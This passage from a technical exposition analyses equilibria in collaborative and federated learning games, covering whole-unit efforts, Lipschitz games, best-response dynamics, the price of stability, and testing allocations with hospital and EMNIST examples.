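The possible cut shrinks in proportion to h, but an exact equilibrium can appear and disappear as the unit gets smaller. In the three-player ring with w = 1 and a target of 3, each player's effort and its neighbour's must add up to at least 3, and everyone exerts 1.5 in the continuous equilibrium. As with the learners who share samples, an exact equilibrium exists only if the number of units needed is even.

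| Unit | Units needed | Exact equilibrium | 1.5 rounded up | Largest possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | None | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 each | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 15 | None | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 1.5 each | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 75 | None | 1.52 | 0.04 |

With units of 0.2, everyone exerts 1.6 after rounding, so each player has 3.2 and could cut effort by one unit. Making the unit smaller does not guarantee an exact equilibrium, because none exists when the unit is 3 divided by any odd number. With a unit of 3/1,001, however, a player could cut effort by only about 0.003.

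In this ring, the general bound is 3h, but the largest cut is h. The bound allows for help from both of the other players, but only one of them helps, which reduces the bound to 2h. Players can cut only by whole units, so they can cut by at most one unit.

A learner cannot collect a fraction of a sample, so it can only change its effort by whole samples. When everyone needs many samples, one sample is a smaller share of a learner's effort. If a learner and its neighbour need three samples between them and each takes two, either could take one fewer and save half of its effort. If they need 301 and each takes 151, taking one fewer would save less than 1%.

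### Lotteries between neighbouring whole numbers

The three learners with a target of 0.9 had an equilibrium when they could randomize between taking one and two samples. The theorem of Blum and colleagues guarantees an equilibrium if results are well-behaved when averaged over the draws.

To check this, let M_i be the probability that none of learner i's own samples settles a given point. Each learner has two points, so M_i is (½)^n with n samples, and expected accuracy is

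1 − ½M_i M_(i−1).

A learner acting alone needs M_i = 0.2. Two samples give M_i = 0.25 and three give 0.125, so by linear interpolation its stand-alone effort is 2.4. When every learner's effort is between 0 and 2.4, the smallest own slope is ½ × 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.0125, and the largest cross slope is ½ × ½ = 0.25. An equilibrium exists because the own slope is always positive.

To find it, suppose every learner takes two samples with probability p and one otherwise. Then M = ½ − p/4 for each learner. The target requires ½M² = 0.1, so M is about 0.447 and p is about 0.21. Each learner therefore takes about 1.21 samples on average.

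Together, the learners take about 3.6 samples on average. If they had to choose whole numbers and reach 0.9 for certain, they would need at least five. The lottery requires fewer because it meets the target only on average, but that may be enough for a learner that repeatedly trains new models. Over 100 independent rounds, its average accuracy would usually be within 0.007 of the target.

Blum and colleagues note that lotteries with the same average effort can lead to different expected results. For example, a lottery between one and two samples that averages 1.2 samples gives an M of 0.45, while taking three samples with probability 0.4 and none otherwise has the same average but gives an M of 0.65. Because each further sample reduces M by less than the one before, a lottery between neighbouring whole numbers always gives the lowest M for a given average. The equilibrium therefore still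 holds if learners may use any lottery.

### Many players with little influence

In the ring, one neighbour's choice can decide whether a player needs to contribute at all. In a large group, a single player may hardly matter to anyone else. Azrieli and Shmaya (2011), in *Lipschitz Games*, measure this by the largest amount δ by which one player's change of strategy can alter another player's payoff. They prove that a game with n players and at most m strategies each has a pure ε-equilibrium if

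δ ≤ ε/√(8n ln(2mn)).

In an ε-equilibrium, nobody can gain more than ε by changing their own strategy. The theorem assumes a finite number of strategies, so it applies directly to whole-number effort. It doesn't require mutual links or any particular pattern of influence.

For 100 players with two strategies each, the square root is √(800 × ln 400), or about 69. If we accept that a player might gain up to 0.1 by switching strategies, one player may change another's payoff by at most about 0.0014. The 99 others together could still change that player's payoff by as much as 0.14, which is more than the accepted gain of 0.1.

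A simpler argument works if influence is even smaller, with δ at most ε/(2n), or 0.0005 in this example. Starting from any list of strategies, all players switch at once to a best response to that list. For each player, the others' switches change the payoff from each strategy by less than ε/2. The player's best available payoff can therefore rise by less than ε/2, and its actual payoff can fall by less than ε/2, so it can gain less than ε by switching again.

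Azrieli and Shmaya's proof allows more influence because the effects of many independent choices tend to cancel out. By Nash's theorem, the game has a mixed equilibrium, and they draw one strategy for each player from it. For any player and any strategy, the bound on δ ensures that the payoff against the drawn strategies differs from its average by more than ε/2 with probability less than 1/(mn). There are at most mn player-strategy pairs, so there is a positive chance that no difference exceeds ε/2. In such a draw, each player's payoff is at most ε/2 below its average, and no alternative gives more than ε/2 above that average, so nobody can gain more than ε by switching.

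An example by Azrieli and Shmaya shows that the bound is nearly the best possible. They divide an even number n of players into two equal groups. Each player chooses heads or tails once and plays matching pennies with that choice against everyone in the other group. For a suitable assignment of who wants to match whom, this game has no pure ⅓-equilibrium when n is large. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and a player's influence on another's payoff is at most 60/√n.

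The limit on influence is much looser in anonymous games, where a player cares only about how many others choose each strategy, not who they are. These games have a pure ε-equilibrium whenever δ is at most ε/(2m), however many players there are. With two strategies and ε = 0.1, the limit on δ is 0.025 instead of 0.0014.

Azrieli and Shmaya also show that δ can be large if other players hardly affect how much a player gains by switching. For example, if results are linear and each player maximizes its result minus its cost, the others' efforts can raise its payoff a lot but never change its best choice.

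### Why a hard target falls outside the theorem

With a hard target, a small change in one player's effort can have a large effect on another's payoff. Suppose reaching the target is worth 1 to a player, and the result only just meets it. If one other player cuts back slightly, the result falls below the target and the first player's payoff drops by 1. So δ is at least 1, however many players there are. For 100 players with two strategies each, the theorem then guarantees only that nobody can gain more than 69 by switching strategies, which is uninformative because nothing in the game is worth more than 1.

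The theorem can apply if a player's loss from falling short is proportional to the shortfall. Suppose 100 hospitals each decide whether to label one batch of scans, and each percentage point by which a hospital falls short of its accuracy target is as bad for it as the cost of labelling a batch. If one hospital's batch changes another's accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points, there is an approximate pure equilibrium in which no hospital could gain more than 7% of the cost of a batch by changing its decision. But these spillovers are very weak, since all the other hospitals together improve a hospital's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

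### From players to populations

Replacing each player with a group can turn a mixed equilibrium into a pure one. In the ring where being served was worth ten times the cost of contributing, each player contributed with probability 0.9. Now put ten players in each of the three positions. A player is served if it contributes, and otherwise with a probability equal to the share of contributors in the previous group. There is then a pure equilibrium in which nine players in each group contribute. Contributing uses up a tenth of the reward, and not contributing gives a 90% chance of the full reward. Both give an expected payoff of 90% of the reward, so nobody gains by switching.

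*Small Support Approximate Equilibria in Large Games* (Babichenko, 2018) applies this construction to any finite game by splitting every player into k copies, each of which plays against the average behaviour of each other player's copies. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, one copy can change another's payoff by at most 1/k. A pure ε-equilibrium among the copies then gives an ε-equilibrium of the original game in lotteries whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/k.

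Goldberg and Katzman (2022), in *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games*, use the same construction to show that these pure equilibria can be hard to find. Any method that found them quickly in the enlarged game would also quickly find approximate mixed equilibria of the original, which is already PPAD-hard. They prove that the problem is PPAD-complete, meaning that it belongs to the class PPAD and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. This holds for some fixed ε when each player's influence is of the order of n^(−3/4), which is small enough for Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem to guarantee an equilibrium in large games. It holds even if each player has only two strategies and its payoff is the sum of its payoffs in separate two-player games. If influence is at most ε/(2n), by contrast, one round of simultaneous best responses finds a pure ε-equilibrium.

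## Computing an equilibrium and testing an existing allocation

The existence theorem for well-behaved results guarantees an equilibrium but does not show how to compute one. The simplest way to look for one is to start from any list of efforts, replace each effort with that player's best response to the others, and repeat. If the list stops changing, it is a fixed point of the best-response map and therefore an equilibrium. Whether it stops changing depends on how strongly the players react to each other.

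### Repeated best response

In the three-player ring with w = 0.5 and a target of 1, players who all start at 0 move to 1, then to 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, halving their distance from the equilibrium of 2/3 each round. In the hospital example, the hospitals label 900 scans, then 450, then 675, and after ten rounds they are within one scan of the equilibrium of 600.

The same happens in any game with well-behaved results if spillovers are weak enough. A best response moves by at most c₁/c₂ times the total change in the others' efforts. Take two lists of efforts for k players in which no player's effort differs by more than d. For each player, the other k − 1 efforts differ by at most (k − 1)d in total, so the best responses differ by at most qd, where

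q = (k − 1)c₁/c₂.

If q is below 1, the map is a contraction, so it brings any two different lists closer together. The game then has only one equilibrium, because the map leaves every equilibrium unchanged and so could not bring two of them closer. Repeated best responses converge to that equilibrium from any starting point, because each round multiplies the distance to it by at most q.

The ring with w = 0.5 narrowly fails this test, because q = 2 × 0.5 = 1. The formula assumes that every player gets help from all the others, but a ring player has only one helper. A sharper version adds up the largest cross slopes for each player, divides the sum by that player's smallest own slope, and takes the highest ratio as q. In the ring this gives q = w = 0.5, which matches the halving.

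If results come from training runs rather than a formula, we can find a best response by bisection. We test the midpoint of the range from 0 to the stand-alone effort, keep the lower half if the midpoint meets the target and the upper half if it does not, and repeat. For a hospital with a stand-alone effort of 900 scans, ten tests narrow the range to less than one scan.

### When responses cycle

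With w = 1, the ring's players go from 0 to 1 and back forever, although the game has an equilibrium at ½ each. They overreact, and the usual remedy is damping, or moving only part of the way towards the best response. If all three start at 0 and move halfway, they reach ½ in one round. From unequal starting efforts, each round reduces the straight-line distance to the equilibrium by about 13%.

Damping does not always lead to an equilibrium. If a unit of the neighbour's effort were worth two or more of one's own, small differences between the players would grow, however short the steps. The ring would still have exactly one equilibrium, at 1/(1 + w), but the players' efforts would circle around it. For one-way networks in general, the hardness results of Papadimitriou and Peng make it unlikely that any method is always fast.

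When q equals 1, uniqueness can also fail, as in the earlier example where any division of one unit of effort between two players was an equilibrium. Halfway steps take these players to an equilibrium in one round, but the starting point determines which one. From (0, 0) they reach (0.5, 0.5), and from (0.2, 0.6) they reach (0.3, 0.7), because the steps preserve the difference between their efforts. If they instead take turns from (0, 0), the player who moves first supplies the whole unit of effort.

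### Linear results

When u = Wθ, there is a way to describe every equilibrium without following the players' responses. A list of efforts is a stable equilibrium exactly if, for every player i,

- θ_i ≥ 0,
- u_i(θ) − μ_i ≥ 0, and
- θ_i(u_i(θ) − μ_i) = 0.

The last condition means that a player either contributes nothing or meets its target exactly, since a contributor with a surplus could cut its effort and still meet its target. Together, the conditions form a linear complementarity problem.

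With few players, we can find an equilibrium by trying each possible set of contributors. Suppose two hospitals value each other's scans at half their own, and need the equivalent of 900 and 360 of their own scans. If both contribute, their efforts must satisfy θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ = 900 and 0.5θ₁ + θ₂ = 360, but then hospital 2's effort would be −120, which is impossible. If only hospital 1 contributes, it labels 900 scans, which gives hospital 2 the equivalent of 450, more than it needs. If only hospital 2 contributes, it labels 360 scans, which gives hospital 1 the equivalent of only 180. So the only equilibrium is for hospital 1 to do all the labelling.

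With 20 players there are more than a million possible sets. Carlton Lemke's pivoting algorithm from the 1960s moves from one candidate set to another and always reaches a solution if no weight is negative and each player's own weight is positive. It is usually fast, but in the worst case the number of steps grows exponentially.

### A convex program for the cheapest equilibrium

If there are several equilibria, a coordinator may want the one with the least total effort. Blum and colleagues find it by minimising the sum of all θ_i subject to

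Wθ ≥ μ, θ ≥ 0 and θᵀWθ − μᵀθ ≤ 0.

The expression in the last constraint is the sum of the products θ_i(u_i − μ_i). The other constraints make every product nonnegative, so the sum can be 0 or less only if each product is 0. The points that satisfy all the constraints are therefore exactly the stable equilibria.

Blum and colleagues assume that W is symmetric and positive semidefinite, meaning that xᵀWx is at least zero for every list of numbers x. The last constraint is then convex, so any weighted average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. Standard software can solve this problem efficiently because a search that keeps reducing total effort cannot get stuck at an equilibrium that only has less total effort than those near it. The rewards for discovered cases satisfy the assumption automatically.

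The program does not require W to be symmetric. It is convex as long as xᵀWx is never negative, which holds in the one-way ring for every w up to 2. The program can therefore find the ring's equilibrium at w = 1, where undamped best responses cycle.

Random coverage does not fit this approach. If the accuracy target is 0.75, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both equilibria for the two players who sample from the same two points. At their average, (0.5, 0.5), accuracy is only about 0.72, so the average is not an equilibrium.

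The lack of convexity also makes it harder to find the equilibrium with the least total effort. With equal efforts, each player has to exert about 0.59 to reach 0.75, so the total is about 1.17, compared with 1 at the two equilibria with the least effort. Between those two lies a curve of equilibria with higher totals, and a search that gradually reduces total effort along the curve will stop at whichever end is downhill from its start. In a larger game the two ends can have different totals, so the search may miss the lower one. Blum and colleagues take the lack of convexity as a sign that finding the best equilibrium is intractable. It rules out this convex program, but it does not prove that no fast method exists.

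### Learning while the model trains

Recent work on federated learning studies players who adjust their contributions during training. These players mostly weigh benefits against costs and have no fixed targets.

In the algorithm of Maleki and colleagues, each participant changes its dataset size after every training round by taking a small step in the direction that raises its own net payoff. If the game is strongly monotone, the sizes converge to the only Nash equilibrium, and each round multiplies the distance by at most

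1 − mγ/2.

Here γ is the step size, which may be at most m/L², where m is the constant in the definition of strong monotonicity and L is an upper bound on how fast the players' marginal losses change.

Suppose a ring player with w = 0.5 has x units of useful data, a result of 2x − x²/2 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort. Its marginal loss is x − 1, so its best response is the same as with a target of 1. Here m = 0.75 and L = 1.5, which allows steps of up to 1/3 and guarantees that the distance shrinks by at least 12.5% per round. Full best responses would halve the distance each round, but a participant taking small steps only has to know how its payoff changes near its current effort, which is easier to measure than a best response.

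Maleki and colleagues also consider monotone games with several equilibria. They add a term to each player's step that favours lower collective loss and gradually vanishes, and prove that a weighted average of the dataset sizes converges to the equilibrium with the lowest collective loss. If two players can fully use each other's data and the collective loss is the sum of their squared efforts, the method selects the equilibrium in which they split the effort equally.

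Meghrazi and colleagues prove a similar convergence result for n players who all take gradient steps. Each round multiplies the distance to equilibrium by at most √(1 − λ²/(n²L²)), where λ measures how strongly payoffs curve downwards and L bounds their second derivatives. Even in the best case, λ = L, this factor is about 0.9994 for 30 players, which guarantees only that the distance halves about every 1,250 rounds. Their experiments with 30 players ran for at most 600 rounds, so we can infer little from the guarantee about how close those players came to equilibrium.

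Most of Meghrazi and colleagues' simulated players were worse off for hundreds of rounds than if they had trained alone, so the researchers tried capping contributions to limit each player's accumulated loss. With small loss limits, total contributions fell to zero within 20 rounds in 56 of 57 runs. Early in training, the shared model is worse than one a player could train alone, so every player is behind. The caps then force contributions down, and the model never improves enough for anyone to catch up. Waiting 100 rounds before applying the caps prevented the collapse when players had fairly similar data. When their data differed greatly, contributions to an image classifier still collapsed in five of six runs.

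### Rewards that make efforts jump

*Nonlinear Equilibrium Transitions in a Potential Game Model for Federated Learning* (Liu, Wang and Zuazua, 2026) studies a server that pays participants more per unit of effort when average effort is higher. Players therefore do more when others do more, unlike players with targets. Each player's reward is a factor λ times its effort times the average effort, and its cost is proportional to the square of its effort. If players have equal amounts of data and keep their effort constant over training, there is exactly one equilibrium for every λ except possibly one critical value.

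In their two-player example, efforts lie between 1 and 5, and the cost is the square of the effort. If the limits don't bind, each player's best response is

λ/(4 − 2λ)

times the other's effort. This multiplier is 1 when λ = 4/3. Every pair of equal efforts is then an equilibrium. For a slightly lower λ, both players exert 1, and for a slightly higher one, both exert 5. Above 4/3 the best-response map is no longer a contraction, yet the equilibrium is still unique, so the contraction test is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

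Liu and colleagues prove that players who take turns choosing their best response converge to the unique equilibrium, provided λ is not critical and is low enough that each player's payoff is concave in their own effort. In their training experiments with 1,000 and 3,000 simulated participants, accuracy improved most when the reward factor crossed the critical value. If a server's reward is slightly too low, participants may therefore put in much less effort than expected.

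### Everyone reconsidering at once

The timing of moves matters when players only decide whether to join. In *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, Yi, Niu and Wei (2025) study players who choose between training a model alone and joining a group. A larger group has more data, but its model suits a player less if the group's average data differ from the player's own. After each round, everyone who would have gained by switching switches at the same time. Yi and colleagues show that if somebody joins at the start, the players reach an equilibrium, or get close to one, in finite time. They assume that the data are evenly spaced and that all equilibria where somebody joins have the same odd number of participants.

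However, they may never settle. Suppose four hospitals have data at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a scale. Training alone costs each hospital 1.75, and joining a group of s members costs 1.75/s plus the distance between the hospital's position and the group's average. If all four join, the average is 2.5. Hospitals 1 and 4 each have a cost of 0.44 + 1.5 = 1.94, so both leave. With only hospitals 2 and 3 in the group, hospital 1 or 4 could rejoin alone at a cost of 0.58 + 1 = 1.58, so both return and the cycle repeats.

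If only hospital 1 leaves, the remaining three are in equilibrium. Hospital 4 then pays 1.58 and wants to stay, while hospital 1 would pay 1.94 if it returned. Letting the hospitals decide one at a time would therefore end the cycle, but someone would have to coordinate their turns.

### The cost of stability

An equilibrium can require far more effort than is needed to meet every target. The price of stability is the least total effort in any stable equilibrium divided by the least total effort that meets every target. Blum and colleagues use a game with one core player and many petals to show how high this ratio can be.

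The example has a core and 100 petals in ten groups of ten. A unit of the core's effort is worth 0.1 to every petal, and a unit of a petal's effort is worth 0.1 to the core and to each of the nine other petals in its group. Each player's own effort counts in full, and each player's target is 1.

If the core exerts 10 and the petals nothing, each petal gets exactly 1 and all targets are met. No lower total effort is possible, because the petals' results must add up to at least 100. A unit of effort from the core adds 10 to that sum, while a unit from a petal adds only 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9.

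But the core needs only 1 for itself, so it would not exert 10. If it exerts less, the petals have to exert effort themselves, and their combined effort soon gives the core more than it needs. In the only equilibrium, the core exerts nothing and each petal exerts 1/1.9, or about 0.526. Total effort is 52.6, more than five times the minimum, and the core's result is 5.26, although its target is 1.

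The least total effort depends on what else we require besides meeting the targets:

| Further requirement | Core | Each petal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Nobody works more than it would alone | 1 | 0.474 | 48.4 |
| Nobody envies a lighter load | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| Nobody can cut its effort | 0 | 0.526 | 52.6 |

Most of the increase arises because the core no longer has to do ten times its stand-alone effort. Apart from that, the equilibrium requires only about 9% more effort than necessary. If participation is voluntary, a coordinator could therefore save less than the price of stability of 5.26 suggests.

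With b petals in √b groups and weights of 1/√b, the least total is √b and the equilibrium total is b/(2 − 1/√b). The equilibrium total is therefore slightly more than √b/2 times the least total, or about 50 times for 10,000 petals. Blum and colleagues use this family, and a similar one with random coverage, to prove that the price of stability can be at least on the order of √k for k players, even with well-behaved results.

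In other games, requiring an equilibrium does not raise total effort. Blum and colleagues prove that if W is symmetric and positive semidefinite, all targets are equal and everyone contributes in the equilibrium with the lowest total effort, then no other list of efforts meets the targets with a lower total. Everyone contributes if each player's cross slopes add up to less than its own slope, because the others' help can then never meet a player's whole target. This is also the sharper form of the contraction condition, so repeated best responses in these games lead to the lowest possible total. If some players contribute nothing, the total is the lowest that meets the contributors' own targets using only their efforts. The petals, for example, need a total of at least 52.6 to meet their own targets by themselves.

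### Withholding information

Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Platforms for Efficient and Incentive-Aware Collaboration*, propose reducing this cost by controlling what the players know. In their model, a platform knows how useful each player's data are to the others. The players know the shape of the network but not their own positions in it. The platform announces a random rule for recommending efforts, then privately gives each player a recommendation.

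The main example is a double star, in which two linked centres each have their own leaves. Every link has a weight of 1, and every player needs a total effort of 1. With 100 leaves per centre, the two centres could meet everyone's needs by exerting 1 each, for a total of 2. This is not an equilibrium, because each centre would get enough from the other without exerting any effort itself. In the equilibrium with the least total effort, one centre exerts 1, the other exerts nothing, and the 100 leaves of the inactive centre exert 1 each, for a total of 101.

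Now suppose that, with a probability of about 91%, the platform recommends an effort of 0.914 to each of the two centres and nothing to the leaves. Otherwise it recommends 0.914 to each of the 200 leaves and nothing to the centres. A player told to work doesn't know whether it is a centre with help or a leaf without any. There are so many leaves that it is probably one of them, so it expects only 0.086 units of help and has no reason to do less than the platform recommends. A player told to do nothing expects 1 unit of help. The expected total effort is about 17.6.

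Haghtalab and colleagues prove that if all links have a weight of 1, such a rule can always keep the expected total for n players to at most the order of √n times the minimum. When the weights differ, they compare the total with the minimum achievable if no player does more than they would alone. Such a rule can then keep the total to at most the order of n^(2/3) times that minimum if the weights have a positive lower limit, and n^(3/4) times it in general.

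These savings are a problem for players with hard targets. In the double star, every leaf ends up with 0.914 under either recommendation, so it always misses its target of 1. The rule works because a player averages over the positions it might occupy, including that of a centre with 100 working leaves. A hospital at a leaf would discover the shortfall if it learned its position or measured the finished model's accuracy on its own patients.

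### Testing an allocation

To test whether an existing allocation is a stable equilibrium, we first check that every player meets its target. We then cut one player's effort, hold the others fixed, retrain the model and check whether that player still meets its target. If it does, the allocation is not an equilibrium. We then restore that player's original effort and repeat the test for each of the other players.

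We need to test only one cut per player, the smallest saving that matters to it. More effort never lowers a player's result, so if cutting 20 scans makes the player miss its target, any larger cut does too. If the player still meets its target with 20 fewer scans, we can use bisection to find the most it could save.

Suppose the three hospitals in the ring label 700, 550 and 650 scans. Each then has at least 900 useful scans. Hospital 1 gets the equivalent of 325 from hospital 3, so it could cut its labelling to 575 without falling below 900. Hospital 2 cannot cut at all, and hospital 3 could cut to 625. The largest saving any one hospital could make is 125 scans.

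When the best-response map is a contraction and no player's effort is more than g away from its best response, no effort is more than g/(1 − q) away from its equilibrium value. Here g is 125 scans and q is 0.5, so the limit is 250 scans. The largest actual difference is 100. Without a contraction, small possible savings don't guarantee that an equilibrium is nearby.

Training is partly random, so a single run can be misleading. We have to decide in advance whether a player needs to meet its target on average or in, say, 95% of runs, and then repeat each test enough times to tell whether it does. We also have to compare runs where we cut a player's effort with runs where we don't, because if the player often misses its target even at full effort, a miss after a cut is weak evidence that it needed the effort.

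### An experiment with handwritten characters

Blum and colleagues ran such a test in 2021 on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They created four participants, each with 1,600 characters for training and 400 for checking accuracy. Two had mostly characters that a model learns from slowly, and two had mostly easier ones. To sort the characters, they trained small networks on random samples 10,000 times and recorded how long each network took to reach 60% accuracy.

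The shared model was a four-layer neural network that had already reached about 55% accuracy on other data. Each participant wanted 70% on its own characters. Blum and colleagues compared federated averaging, in which all participants contribute equally, with a method they call MW-FED, which gives participants that have not reached their target a larger share of the work in the next round, so those that have do less.

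The researchers ran each method 100 times. With full contributions, federated averaging brought all four participants to the target of 70% accuracy by the tenth epoch in every run. The researchers then had one randomly chosen participant use only part of its training data. With 25% of its data, or 400 characters, that participant still reached the target by the tenth epoch in 94% of cases under federated averaging and 45% under MW-FED. No participant reached the target when training alone with half of its data or less, so those who cut back were relying on the others.

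Equal contributions under federated averaging were therefore far from a stable equilibrium. MW-FED came closer, but a participant could still often drop three quarters of its data. With 100 runs, chance could shift these percentages by several points, which is small compared with the gap between 94% and 45%.

The experiment measured savings in data, not in computing. Under federated averaging, a participant that cut back on data still trained on batches of the same size in every round, but drew them from fewer distinct characters. Data are the main cost for a hospital that pays radiologists to label scans. Battery use may matter more for a phone that already has its data, and the test would then have to reduce the number of training steps.

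A participant can also leave once it is content with the current model. Han, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning*, found that such departures make the final model less robust and worse at generalising, and that current training algorithms do not discourage them. They propose an algorithm that provably prevents departures while converging to a model that works for everyone. In the EMNIST experiment, by contrast, the participant stayed and used less data.

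### Why steady payoffs are not enough

Pang and colleagues instead tracked the payoffs of four randomly chosen participants during training. Because these payoffs stayed roughly constant, they concluded that the participants had reached an equilibrium.

But in their model participants choose their efforts once, before training starts, and those efforts determine the payoffs, which would be just as steady at any other efforts. The payoffs fluctuated mainly because the server compares each participant with a randomly chosen peer. Similarly, the three hospitals would get perfectly steady results if each labelled 900 scans in every round, although any one of them could cut back.

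If participants could change their efforts between rounds and did so whenever they would gain, efforts that stopped changing would be a fixed point. Steady payoffs would not be enough to show this, because payoffs can stay the same while efforts change.

Pang and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They varied one participant's effort while the others kept to their calculated optimal efforts, and averaged the payoffs over five rounds. The participant's average payoff was highest at its calculated optimum. This tests the Nash equilibrium condition for only one participant. To confirm an equilibrium, they would have to repeat the test for each of the others.
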